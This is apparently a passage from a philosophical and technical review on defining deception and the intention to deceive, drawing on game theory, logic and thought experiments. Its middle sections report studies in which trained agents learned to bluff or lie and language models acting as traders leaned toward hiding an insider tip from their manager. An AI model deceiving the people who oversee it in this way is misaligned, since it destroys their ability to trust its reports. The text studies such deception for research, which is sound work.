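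They take deceiving to be intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true, a definition they credit to Carson. Formally, *S* deceives *T* about a proposition if:

1. *S* intends to bring about *T*'s decision.
2. *T* believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. *S* does not believe it.

The main example is a game between a defender, who is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and an attacker, who can't tell which. The defender defends or retreats, and the attacker sees this and then decides whether to attack. The defender gets 2 for avoiding an attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone.

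In one equilibrium, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only those who retreat. We can check each condition:

1. Always defending is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 to the defender. The honest policy of retreating when weak is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because a defender who retreats gets attacked. If the attacker were never going to attack, honesty would be worth 3. So the defender intends to prevent an attack.
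2. The attacker never attacks, just as if it knew that the defender was strong, and it would attack if it knew that the defender was weak. So it believes that the defender is strong, which is false when the defender is weak.
3. The defender defends whether it is strong or weak. Its behaviour does not depend on its strength, so it does not believe that it is strong.

A weak defender therefore deceives the attacker. In this equilibrium the bluff always works, but the definition doesn't require that. If a bluff deterred the attacker only one time in ten, then with these payoffs bluffing would be worth 0.2 and retreating 1, so a weak defender would do better to retreat. If avoiding an attack were worth 20, bluffing at those odds would be worth 2, and the defender would bluff while expecting to fail. It would still deceive the attacker whenever the bluff worked.

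The first condition requires the speaker to intend the target's decision but not the false belief, so it counts some unintended misunderstandings as deception. Suppose that Steffi tells Paul about the talk on "Lewis and the Christians" because she wants him to come, and he comes only because he thinks it is about C. S. Lewis. Steffi intends his decision, he has a false belief, and she does not share it. By these conditions she has deceived him, even though she had no idea that he would misunderstand her. To exclude this case, we would have to require that she intend the false belief, as in the calculation for Anna, where Ben's belief has its own variable.

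The third condition has a similar problem. Suppose a suspect has mixed up her days and sincerely thinks she was at home, but would have said the same thing if she had known she was out. Because her behaviour would not have changed, she does not count as "believing" that she was at home, so she counts as having deceived Ben if he believes her. On the traditional definition, she has only passed on her own mistake, even if she would have lied had she known the truth.

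### Tests on trained agents

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried the definition on simple learning agents, using the version in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a longer paper by Ward and others. In their first experiment, a defender learned to play the game above by trial and error against an attacker with a fixed policy. A program then checked the three conditions in every possible setting.

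Without constraints, the defender learned to bluff. Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways of preventing this. The first trained the defender as if it had no influence on the attacker's decision. The second, called shielding, rejected any policy that the program classified as deceptive. Both produced the honest policy, which by the calculation above gives the defender 0.1 less per game than bluffing.

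In the second game, the signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a message to a target, who bets on what the number is. The signaller usually gains when the target is right, but one time in ten it can gain more if the target bets on the wrong number. Without precautions, it learned to lie on those occasions. When it was trained as if it could not influence the target, it had nothing to learn, because influencing the target was its only way to gain. Shielding produced the best honest policy. The experiments show that a program can apply the definition, but the games are small enough to solve by hand, so they don't show that it would work on a complicated agent.

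In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied a behavioural test of intention to more complicated systems. An agent behaviourally intends a result if its behaviour changes when the result is fixed in advance. They looked at published experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. It still ran to the end when experimenters put the coin right in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, which had trained with the coin in many places, changed course and so did intend to get it.

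They also tried a few prompts on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. When the user had already said "banana", it stopped hinting, but when the user had said "apple", it kept hinting. By the test, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

Another prompt shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Since GPT-4 no longer translated the text once the user already had this knowledge, the test implies that it had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that mentioning C-4 may have changed how the model interpreted the text, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

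The same thing could happen with people. If we tell the host that his guest already thinks the soup is poisoned, he will drop the joke, but not because it has achieved its aim. An experimenter who just announces that the result has happened can't rule out this mistake, whereas the formal definition avoids it by fixing the guest's belief only as the joke would have affected it.

### Habits and bad bets

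Imagine a car dealer who tells every customer that a car has had one owner. He started saying it because it sells cars, and it still does, but he now says it even to customers who are already convinced. He does not intend them to believe it under the behavioural test, because he would say it anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition depends on what would be best for him rather than what he would actually do. He does intend it under their definition, because the customer's belief makes the claim worth making.

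Neither answer is right for every habitual liar. If the dealer still makes the false claim to get a sale but doesn't notice who is already convinced, the behavioural test is wrong. If he now makes it without thinking, the payoffs show only why the habit would be useful. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) distinguishes strategic from reflexive deception by the deceiver's beliefs. But in both cases the dealer may know that the claim is false and that customers believe it.

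Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their definition based on beliefs and payoffs if an agent takes the best action under every possible intervention and chooses its action over the alternative only when its payoff is strictly higher. The dealer does not meet these conditions, and neither do most people.

Bad bets are a problem even for the definition based on payoffs. Suppose that Anna's chance is only 1%. Telling the story is now worth 1 − 2 = −1, so she would do better to say nothing. She knows this, but she panics and tells it anyway, hoping that Ben will believe her. The second condition fails, so under this definition she does not intend him to believe her, although her aim is the same as it was at 10%. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that people don't have complete probabilities and payoffs, and that maximising expected payoff may not be the right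 rule.

A measure with degrees is less strict. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) defines an "intention quotient", which measures how close an agent's behaviour comes to the best way of reaching a given result. An observer sets thresholds for what counts as evidence for or against intention. If the best story Anna could tell has a 10% chance of convincing Ben, and she picks one with a 9% chance, her behaviour is good evidence that she wants to convince him, even though she will probably fail.

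The same paper also considers the agent's "scope of agency", which the later thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes as the gap between the best and worst it could do. If the gap is small, we can learn little from what the agent does. Anna's gap is at most ten percentage points, so an observer judging her intention only from her behaviour should be cautious. On this approach, long odds weaken the evidence for an intention but don't rule it out.

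### Does the deceiver need a forecast?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does require Anna to give success some probability and to have some idea of what she can expect from speaking and from saying nothing. But she can be as pessimistic as she likes, provided that the lie is still worth telling.

The behavioural definitions do not mention a forecast, but they may involve one indirectly, because they best suit an agent that adapts whenever we fix a result. Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that any agent that can cope with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The agent these definitions suit would then have something like Anna's picture of how her words affect Ben.

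*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that cares only about the immediate reward can act optimally without learning what its actions lead to. The defender that Sahbane and colleagues trained could be like this. To bluff, it only has to learn that defending earns more reward than retreating. It need not represent the attacker's beliefs or predict the attacker's decision. Yet on the behavioural definition it intends to prevent an attack, and it deceives the attacker. Those who find this definition too broad can require the deceiver to have some idea of the effect it is trying to produce. That would exclude a defender this simple but not Anna, who has a clear idea of the effect and only doubts that she will achieve it.

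### Recent definitions for language models

Researchers who study deception in language models disagree about whether its definition should mention intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intention out because the field has not settled whether attributing intentions to these models is useful. It treats deception as a misrepresentation that can influence what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. This definition avoids the question of whether the deceiver expects to be believed, but it does not distinguish Anna from the suspect who gives a false alibi only to have something on the record, if the alibi also helps him.

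*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. This definition builds on a psychological one that counts attempts "whether successful or not", and it does not require the model to expect success. Showing that an attempt was deliberate is difficult, so the paper looks for a pattern in models' wrong answers to puzzles about who can contact whom. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that limited ability could produce the same pattern, and that nobody has shown that the model gains anything by misleading the user.

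Shkolnikov's definition of deceit requires an intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. He imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, but it never denies anything *in order to* mislead.

Shkolnikov looked for that "in order to" by giving two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the role of an automated trader that had received a secret tip about a merger. The trader was asked whether it had received non-public information, and its manager, Amy, would read the answer. In one version of the story Amy knew nothing about the tip, and in the other she had already seen it. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the concealing answer before it produced any words, because the words are chosen partly at random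 and the answer given may be the less probable one.

When there was nothing to gain or lose, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher if Amy did not know than if she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The effect depended heavily on how the question was phrased. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was framed positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively.

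This experiment reverses the original test by making the false belief impossible rather than certain, then checking whether the reason for concealment goes away. Anna would pass, since she would not tell her story to a detective who had watched her drive to the warehouse. The result does not depend on how likely the speaker thinks success is, as long as it is possible.

However, a speaker might also avoid lying to someone who knows the truth because that person would catch them. Even without a stated penalty, the models may have learned from human writing that people dislike being caught. To separate the two explanations, one could add a version in which Amy is already convinced there was no tip and will stay convinced whatever the report says. A model that conceals the tip to mislead her would then have no reason to conceal it, even though it would run no risk of being caught.

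## Results that are foreseen but not aimed at

Anna aims to produce a false belief but does not expect to succeed. Testing whether expecting to produce a false belief is *sufficient* for intending to do so requires speakers who expect to produce one without aiming to. Such speakers are easier to find among people who tell the truth to someone who distrusts them than among liars, because a liar who expects to be believed usually wants to be.

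In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahon repeats a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel says Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because Pavel said "Pinsk" to make him believe he was going to Minsk, when he really is going to Pinsk. Trofim sees through the trick, which is known as a double bluff. Mahon says that if Trofim had concluded that Pavel was going to Minsk, Pavel would have deceived him without lying.

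### Two guards and a traveller

In *On Lying*, a man truthfully warns a distrustful traveller about robbers so that the traveller will walk into them. He too is attempting a double bluff. We can give him an honest counterpart. Suppose two guards work at different gates of a forest, and both know there are robbers on the road ahead. Each meets a traveller who thinks that guards always lie. Each guard says, "There are robbers on this road," and is sure the traveller will conclude that the road is safe.

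- **The dutiful guard** has sworn to tell every traveller what he knows about the road. He gives the warning because of his oath, and he is sorry that it will mislead this traveller.
- **The cunning guard** gets a share of whatever the robbers take. He gives the warning so that the traveller will think the road is safe.

The cunning guard intends to deceive the traveller. The dutiful guard seems not to, since he speaks only because of his oath. His regret is a sign of this, but the oath would still be his only reason for speaking even if he disliked the traveller and was secretly pleased.

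To describe the guards in van Ditmarsch's notation, we need a new kind of hearer, since neither a credulous nor a sceptical hearer concludes the opposite of what he hears. Let *r* be "there are robbers on the road", and suppose that the traveller takes every truthful announcement for a lie. We can then simplify what each guard expects:

1. After a truthful warning, the traveller believes whatever he thinks would be true after a lie. So [!a r] B_b ¬r is equivalent to B_a r → B_b [¡a r] ¬r.
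2. Talking about robbers does not change where they are. So [¡a r] ¬r is equivalent to B_a ¬r → ¬r.
3. The guard's expectation, B_a [!a r] B_b ¬r, is therefore equivalent to B_a (B_a r → B_b (B_a ¬r → ¬r)).
4. The guard believes *r*, and believes that he believes it, so we can drop the condition B_a r.

What remains is

B_a B_b (B_a ¬r → ¬r).

The guard believes that the traveller trusts him to *know* whether the road is safe, but not to be honest about it. A liar who expects a credulous hearer to believe that the road is safe meets the same condition.

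If we define intending to deceive as expecting to produce a false belief, both guards intend to deceive. They have the same beliefs about the robbers, the traveller and the effect of the warning, so every formula about those beliefs has the same truth value for both. Requiring a stronger expectation would not distinguish them, because both are already certain.

### Can beliefs separate the guards?

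A defender of the belief-based definition could accept that both guards intend to deceive. But then the dutiful guard cannot keep his oath to this traveller without intending to deceive him, because the only sentence that would give the traveller a true belief is "There are no robbers on this road", which the guard thinks is false. Augustine says that anyone who wants to avoid lying should say what they think is true and wish only that to be believed. Only the dutiful guard can follow this advice, although both guards say the same words and expect the same result.

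It is more plausible that both guards *deceive* the traveller. They do on Chisholm and Feehan's looser definition, but that definition requires no intention, so meeting it does not show that the dutiful guard intends to deceive. Other accounts that require no intention might still distinguish between the guards. Krstić argues in *Functional Analysis of Human Deception* that people engage in deception only if the function of their behaviour is to mislead, though they need not intend this or even be aware of it. The function of an official warning is presumably to inform travellers, even if one traveller misunderstands it.

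The guards do have different beliefs about themselves. The cunning guard believes he is speaking in order to mislead the traveller, and the dutiful guard believes he is speaking in order to keep his oath. A definition could use this difference, but only in a language with a formula for "*a* speaks in order that *b* believe ¬r", and that formula already expresses the aim the definition was supposed to explain. In the logic of Sakama and colleagues, people are always right about what they do and do not intend, so B_a I_a q is equivalent to I_a q, and adding the belief to a definition that already includes the intention changes nothing.

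Real people can also be wrong about their reasons. A guard might think he is only keeping his oath when he is after the money. Pepp describes a stranger mistake in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think is False*. A witness to a jewel theft wrongly believes the thieves have injected her with a drug that makes people lie while it seems to them that they are telling the truth. She thinks the drug might not work, so she tries to be honest and tells the police how many thieves were in the getaway car. She believes what she is telling them is false, but Pepp judges that she is being truthful. If she also thinks the police will believe her, she expects to mislead them while trying to inform them.

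Pepp reverses the example with a thief who thinks the police have given her a truth serum. She tries to name the wrong hiding place but believes the serum has probably made her name the right one. Pepp judges that she is lying. In both examples, what the speaker is trying to do differs from what she believes she is doing.

Velleman thinks that an intention is an expectation motivated by a desire for its fulfilment, so he might look instead at where the guards' expectations come from. Only the cunning guard wants the traveller to be misled, but both guards expect this result because they have evidence that the traveller distrusts guards, not because of any desire. In any case, the operator B_a represents only what a person believes, not why they believe it.

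A better way to tell the guards apart is to ask what they would say to a traveller who trusted them. The dutiful guard would give the same warning, while the cunning guard would say that the road was safe. This test gives the right answer, but it depends on what the guards would choose rather than what they believe, so using it means giving up the attempt to define intention by belief alone.

The comparison can also mislead. If someone trusted the cunning guard, he might feel ashamed and tell the truth, but that would not show that he had been honest with the distrustful traveller. The comparison also fails for some kinds of deception. Mahon describes a triple bluff, in which Pavel is going to Minsk but says "Pinsk", hoping that Trofim will take this for a double bluff and conclude that he is going to Pinsk. If Trofim trusted him, Pavel would still say "Pinsk", as an ordinary lie. Trust makes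 no difference to his words, even though he is trying to deceive Trofim in both situations.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition avoids these problems by holding the hearer's belief fixed instead of changing how much the hearer trusts the speaker. Suppose that a traveller who hears nothing takes another road, and that silence is then worth 0 to either guard. The other payoffs are also invented:

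- For the dutiful guard, keeping his oath is worth 10, and misleading the traveller costs him 6 in regret. Giving the warning is worth 4. If he said nothing but the traveller thought the road was safe anyway, he would get −6. He would still have a reason to speak, so he does not intend the false belief.
- For the cunning guard, the loot is worth 6, and giving the warning costs him 1 in effort. Giving it is worth 5. If he said nothing but the traveller thought the road was safe anyway, he would get 6. He would have no reason to speak, so he does intend the false belief.

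### The frightened witness

A liar can also foresee causing a false belief without aiming to cause it. Carson imagines that he has seen a murder and has to testify. He says that he did not see the defendant commit the crime, because he fears the defendant will kill him if he tells the truth. Carson explains that the witness has to give false testimony to save his life but does not have to deceive anyone, so the deception is "merely an unintended 'side effect'" (*Lying and Deception*, 2010, quoted in Mahon's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

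In the version Mahon describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence against the defendant is strong. A witness who therefore expects nobody to believe him neither aims at a false belief nor expects to produce one, so his case does not illustrate a result that is foreseen but not aimed at. If the other evidence is weak instead, and he is sure some of the jurors will believe him, he expects to mislead them, just as the dutiful guard expects to mislead the traveller. Unlike the guard, he does it by saying something he believes is false.

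Whether the witness aims to mislead the jurors depends on the threat. If the defendant's friends will kill him for *testifying* against the defendant, his false statement protects him even if every juror sees through it. If they will kill him for a *conviction*, the statement protects him only if the jurors believe it, so their false belief is a means to his safety rather than a side effect. Carson's description fits the first kind of threat, but a real witness might not know which kind he faced.

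Mahon has a different doubt. Carson thinks that liars warrant what they say, and that warranting a statement normally means inviting others to believe it. The witness therefore seems to invite the jurors to believe his testimony, and Mahon is unsure what it means to do that without intending that they believe it. But people sometimes invite others to do something without intending that they do it. Someone might invite a difficult uncle to a wedding because the family expects it, while hoping that he will stay at home.

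Others deny that the witness is lying. According to Alan Donagan, only a freely made statement can be a lie, and a witness in fear of his life does not speak freely. Mahon also reports an argument by Leland that coerced statements are not genuine assertions. Neither point settles what the witness intends. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint acts under coercion but still intends to hand it over.

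Chisholm and Feehan's definition would count him as a liar if he thinks the jurors have good reason to think he is sincere. Mahon remarks that, strictly speaking, the deception involved in a lie on this definition is "foreseen and not intended". A definition of lying can therefore include expectation without treating it as a kind of intention.

Another possibility is that the witness has what lawyers call an *oblique* intention, which means foreseeing a result as virtually certain without aiming at it. Krstić (2023) argues that the speakers in some supposed examples of lying without an intention to deceive have an oblique intention to deceive. Sneddon (2024), in *Lying and oblique intention*, rejects both this account and the notion of oblique intention itself. The notion also does not distinguish the two guards. If foreseeing the traveller's mistake is enough for an oblique intention, the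 dutiful guard has one too, and we still need a name for what only the cunning guard has.

### Double effect

The *doctrine of double effect* has long led moral philosophers to argue about the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it. The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. According to the doctrine, causing a harm as a side effect of pursuing something good can be permissible, even where causing the same harm as an end or a means would be wrong. The good must also be important enough to justify the harm.

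The usual example compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a weapons factory, knowing the explosion will kill people nearby. The other bombs civilians so that their deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. Both might expect to kill the same number of people, but only the second pilot intends to kill civilians, because their deaths are his means of ending the war. The cunning guard resembles the second pilot, since he uses the traveller's false belief to get his share of the loot. We can accept this difference between the guards without accepting the doctrine's moral conclusion.

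Bratman offers a way to tell an aim from a side effect. Pepp describes his example of a marathon runner who believes that the race will wear down her sneakers. She does not intend to wear them down, because she is not trying to. If they were still in good condition near the end, she would not change her stride or rub the soles with a pumice stone. By contrast, someone trying to hit a moving target adjusts their aim as the target moves.

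We can use the same test on the guards. Suppose the traveller unexpectedly begins to take the warning seriously. The cunning guard will try to look shifty, or perhaps laugh. The dutiful guard will be relieved, and may tell the traveller where to find someone who has seen the robbers.

Bratman thinks, however, that people can do something *intentionally* without intending to do it. If the sneakers are a family heirloom and the runner notices that she is ruining them, Bratman would say that she wears them down intentionally. The dutiful guard notices that he is misleading the traveller and cares about it, so by the same reasoning he misleads the traveller intentionally, although he does not intend to.

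On the traditional definitions, lying requires an *intention* to deceive, but deceiving requires only *intentionally* causing a false belief. On Bratman's view of "intentionally", the dutiful guard could therefore deceive the traveller without attempting to, and the frightened witness could deceive the jurors without lying to them, which is the reverse of what Carson says about lying. To avoid these odd results, we could require a deceiver to aim at the false belief.

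Critics of double effect object that we can draw the line between aims and side effects so finely that almost nobody intends any harm. Philippa Foot imagined explorers in a flooding cave who have some dynamite, and a large man is stuck in the only exit. It would be ridiculous for them to say that they intend only to blow him to pieces and merely foresee that he will die. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the pilot who bombs civilians strictly needs them only to *seem* dead until the war is over.

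A liar can make the same excuse. Anna wants Ben to believe that she was at home, but she doesn't need his belief to be false, and she would be delighted if it were true. So she might say that she intends only the belief and that its falsity is a side effect. Pepp thinks that many lies, if not most, are like this. A guest who boasts of having earned a PhD at ten wants to make that particular claim, and would be happier if it were true.

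If intending to deceive required aiming for the other person's belief to be false, most liars would not intend to deceive. The formula I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p avoids this result because it states separately that a intends b to believe p and that a believes p is false. The dutiful guard does not satisfy the formula, because he does not aim at the traveller's belief, however it is described.

The cunning guard's plan works only by changing what the traveller believes. He chooses his words for their effect on that belief, and would choose others if they worked better. This counts against another excuse he might give, that he wanted the traveller to walk down the road and did not care what the traveller thought.

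This answer does not solve Foot's case. What the explorers do depends on whether the man is in pieces, not on whether he dies, so Bratman's test seems to support their excuse. The problem is less serious for deception, because the belief and the behaviour a deceiver wants often occur without each other. If the traveller set off down the road because he was too tired to go round, the guard could stop talking without having deceived him.

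### Knobe's chairman

Philosophers usually assume that whether someone brought about a side effect intentionally does not depend on whether the effect is good or bad. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested how people use the word "intentionally". He told them about the chairman of a company who decides to start a new programme because it will make a lot of money. The chairman believes the programme will also affect the environment, but doesn't care about this at all. In one version of the story the programme harms the environment, and in the other it helps.

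Knobe found that 82% of people who read about the harm said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe got similar results from another pair of stories with the same structure.

The chairman foresees the result equally clearly in both versions, so foresight cannot explain why so many fewer people said "intentionally" when the result was good. The 82% therefore does not show that foreseeing a result is enough for bringing it about intentionally, and the experiment gives little support to a definition based on what the speaker expects.

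Bratman's distinction between doing something intentionally and intending it does not fully explain the answers either. According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing* (2015), people are also more likely to say that the chairman *intended* the result when it is harmful. They are even more likely to say that he *knew* about it. Since he has the same information in both stories, this suggests that people's disapproval affects how they describe his state of mind.

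*The Dual Process model* (2025) describes this pattern as highly robust, with replications across different stories, age groups and personality traits, but researchers disagree about its cause. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (2015) uses behavioural and brain data to argue that emotion makes people call bad side effects intentional, while a separate process, thinking about what is statistically normal, makes them deny that good side effects are intentional. Adams and Steadman accept Knobe's finding about ordinary language but doubt that it reveals what intentional action is. On their view, people may say "intentionally" partly to convey that the chairman is to blame.

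The chairman does not mislead anyone, so we have to be careful in applying these results to deception. A direct test could compare the dutiful guard, whose warning sends the traveller to the robbers, with a messenger whose truthful words do some good. We could base the messenger on Augustine's remark that some people would have killed themselves if they had known what had happened to their loved ones, and were saved because they thought the news was false. The messenger would have a duty to tell such a man that his son has died, and would be sure that the man will not believe it.

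If people judge these cases as they judge the chairman, more of them will say that the guard misled his hearer intentionally than that the messenger did. The guard's regret might lower the number who say this of him, since the chairman doesn't care. Yet both speakers tell the truth from duty and expect their hearers to conclude the opposite. Augustine sets aside whether the hearer gains or loses when he asks who is lying, and we should do the same when we ask who intends to deceive.

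Neglecting a duty may affect people's judgements in a similar way. Carson says that a tax adviser who fails to mention an exemption "intentionally causes" her client to believe that he cannot save any more tax. In his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece, Mahon doubts that her obligation to mention it shows that she intended to deceive the client. Suppose she knows what her client will conclude, but says nothing only because the explanation would make her late for dinner. Like the dutiful guard, she foresees a false belief but does not aim at it. Unlike him, she is neglecting her duty, which is a good reason to blame her and may make her silence seem more like an attempt to deceive than it is.

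### Comparing the four models

We now compare how the four ways of modelling intention treat Anna, the two guards and the frightened witness. We assume that the witness is sure some jurors will believe him, and that the defendant's friends will punish him only for what he says.

A small model with an intention operator can separate the guards. In situation *s* the traveller thinks that the road is safe, and in situation *t* he believes the warning. Each guard's beliefs are compatible only with *s*, so both expect him to think the road is safe. The cunning guard's intentions are also compatible only with *s*, but the dutiful guard's are compatible with both *s* and *t*. So I_a B_b ¬r is true only of the cunning guard. The logic allows this because it does not require people to intend everything they expect.

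Cohen and Levesque's theory of goals does worse with the dutiful guard, because it can treat expected side effects as goals. The guard is sure that his warning will mislead the traveller, so the traveller is misled in every future the guard has chosen. Unless the guard comes to doubt that the warning will mislead, misleading the traveller counts as one of his goals. A preference relation over the possible results of speaking has the same problem.

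The witness is in the same position as long as he is certain that the jurors will believe him. If he thought that they probably would but might not, he could choose futures in which none of them did, and he would then no longer have the goal of misleading them. It is strange that a little doubt makes this difference, since his reason for lying is the same.

In the table, "yes" means the speaker counts as intending the hearer's false belief. The column on goals uses Cohen and Levesque's original definition, and the last column uses Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

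| Speaker | Expecting the result | Intention operator | Goals and preferences | What the speaker would otherwise have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low-odds liar** (Anna) | No. She does not expect Ben to believe her. | Yes. She can intend his belief without expecting it, unless we add the belief bridge. | Only in part. She has the goal, but not the confidence that a full intention requires. | Yes. She would have no reason to lie if Ben were going to believe the alibi anyway. |
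| **Dutiful truth-teller** | Yes. He is sure that the traveller will think the road is safe. | No. His intentions leave open whether the traveller believes him. | Yes. The traveller is misled in every future that the guard thinks possible. | No. He would still have to keep his oath if the traveller already thought the road was safe. |
| **Cunning truth-teller** | Yes. He expects exactly what the dutiful guard expects. | Yes. The traveller is misled in every situation compatible with his intentions. | Yes. He has chosen to mislead the traveller and is sure that he will. | Yes. He would have no reason to speak if the traveller already thought the road was safe. |
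| **Frightened witness** | Yes. He is sure that some jurors will believe him. | No. His intentions leave open whether any juror believes him. | Yes. He cannot choose a future in which no juror believes him, because he thinks there isn't one. | No. He would still need to testify falsely if the jurors already believed that he saw nothing. |
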